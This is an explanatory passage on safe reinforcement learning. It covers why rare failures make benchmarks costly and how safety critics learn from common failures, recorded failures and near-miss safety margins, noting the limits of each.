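Researchers built these benchmarks to compare algorithms, which takes fewer episodes when failures are common. Suppose one method fails in 10% of episodes and another in 5%. A standard test needs about 430 independent episodes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it would need about 470,000. Rare failures would also make it hard to tell whether a small change to an algorithm had helped.

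A critic may also learn to predict rare failures from common ones. The best evidence for this here is Uesato and colleagues' predictor, which is much like a safety critic. It learned enough from the frequent falls of weaker agents to find the rare falls of a strong one. But the rare falls were similar to the common ones, and the agents all had the same body and task. A critic trained on falls may still be unable to predict a different kind of failure, such as a fire in the robot's battery.

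Recorded failures can help in a similar way, but in *SEVI*, critics trained on demonstrated failures still missed many unsafe runs after modest changes to the scene.

A critic can also learn from near misses, which provide many examples of approaching danger without a catastrophe. A critic trained on safety margins, as JointSAC's is, can rate passing 3 centimetres from a person as more dangerous than passing at 3 metres, even if the robot has never hit anyone. But the designer has to choose what to measure, so the method can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of.
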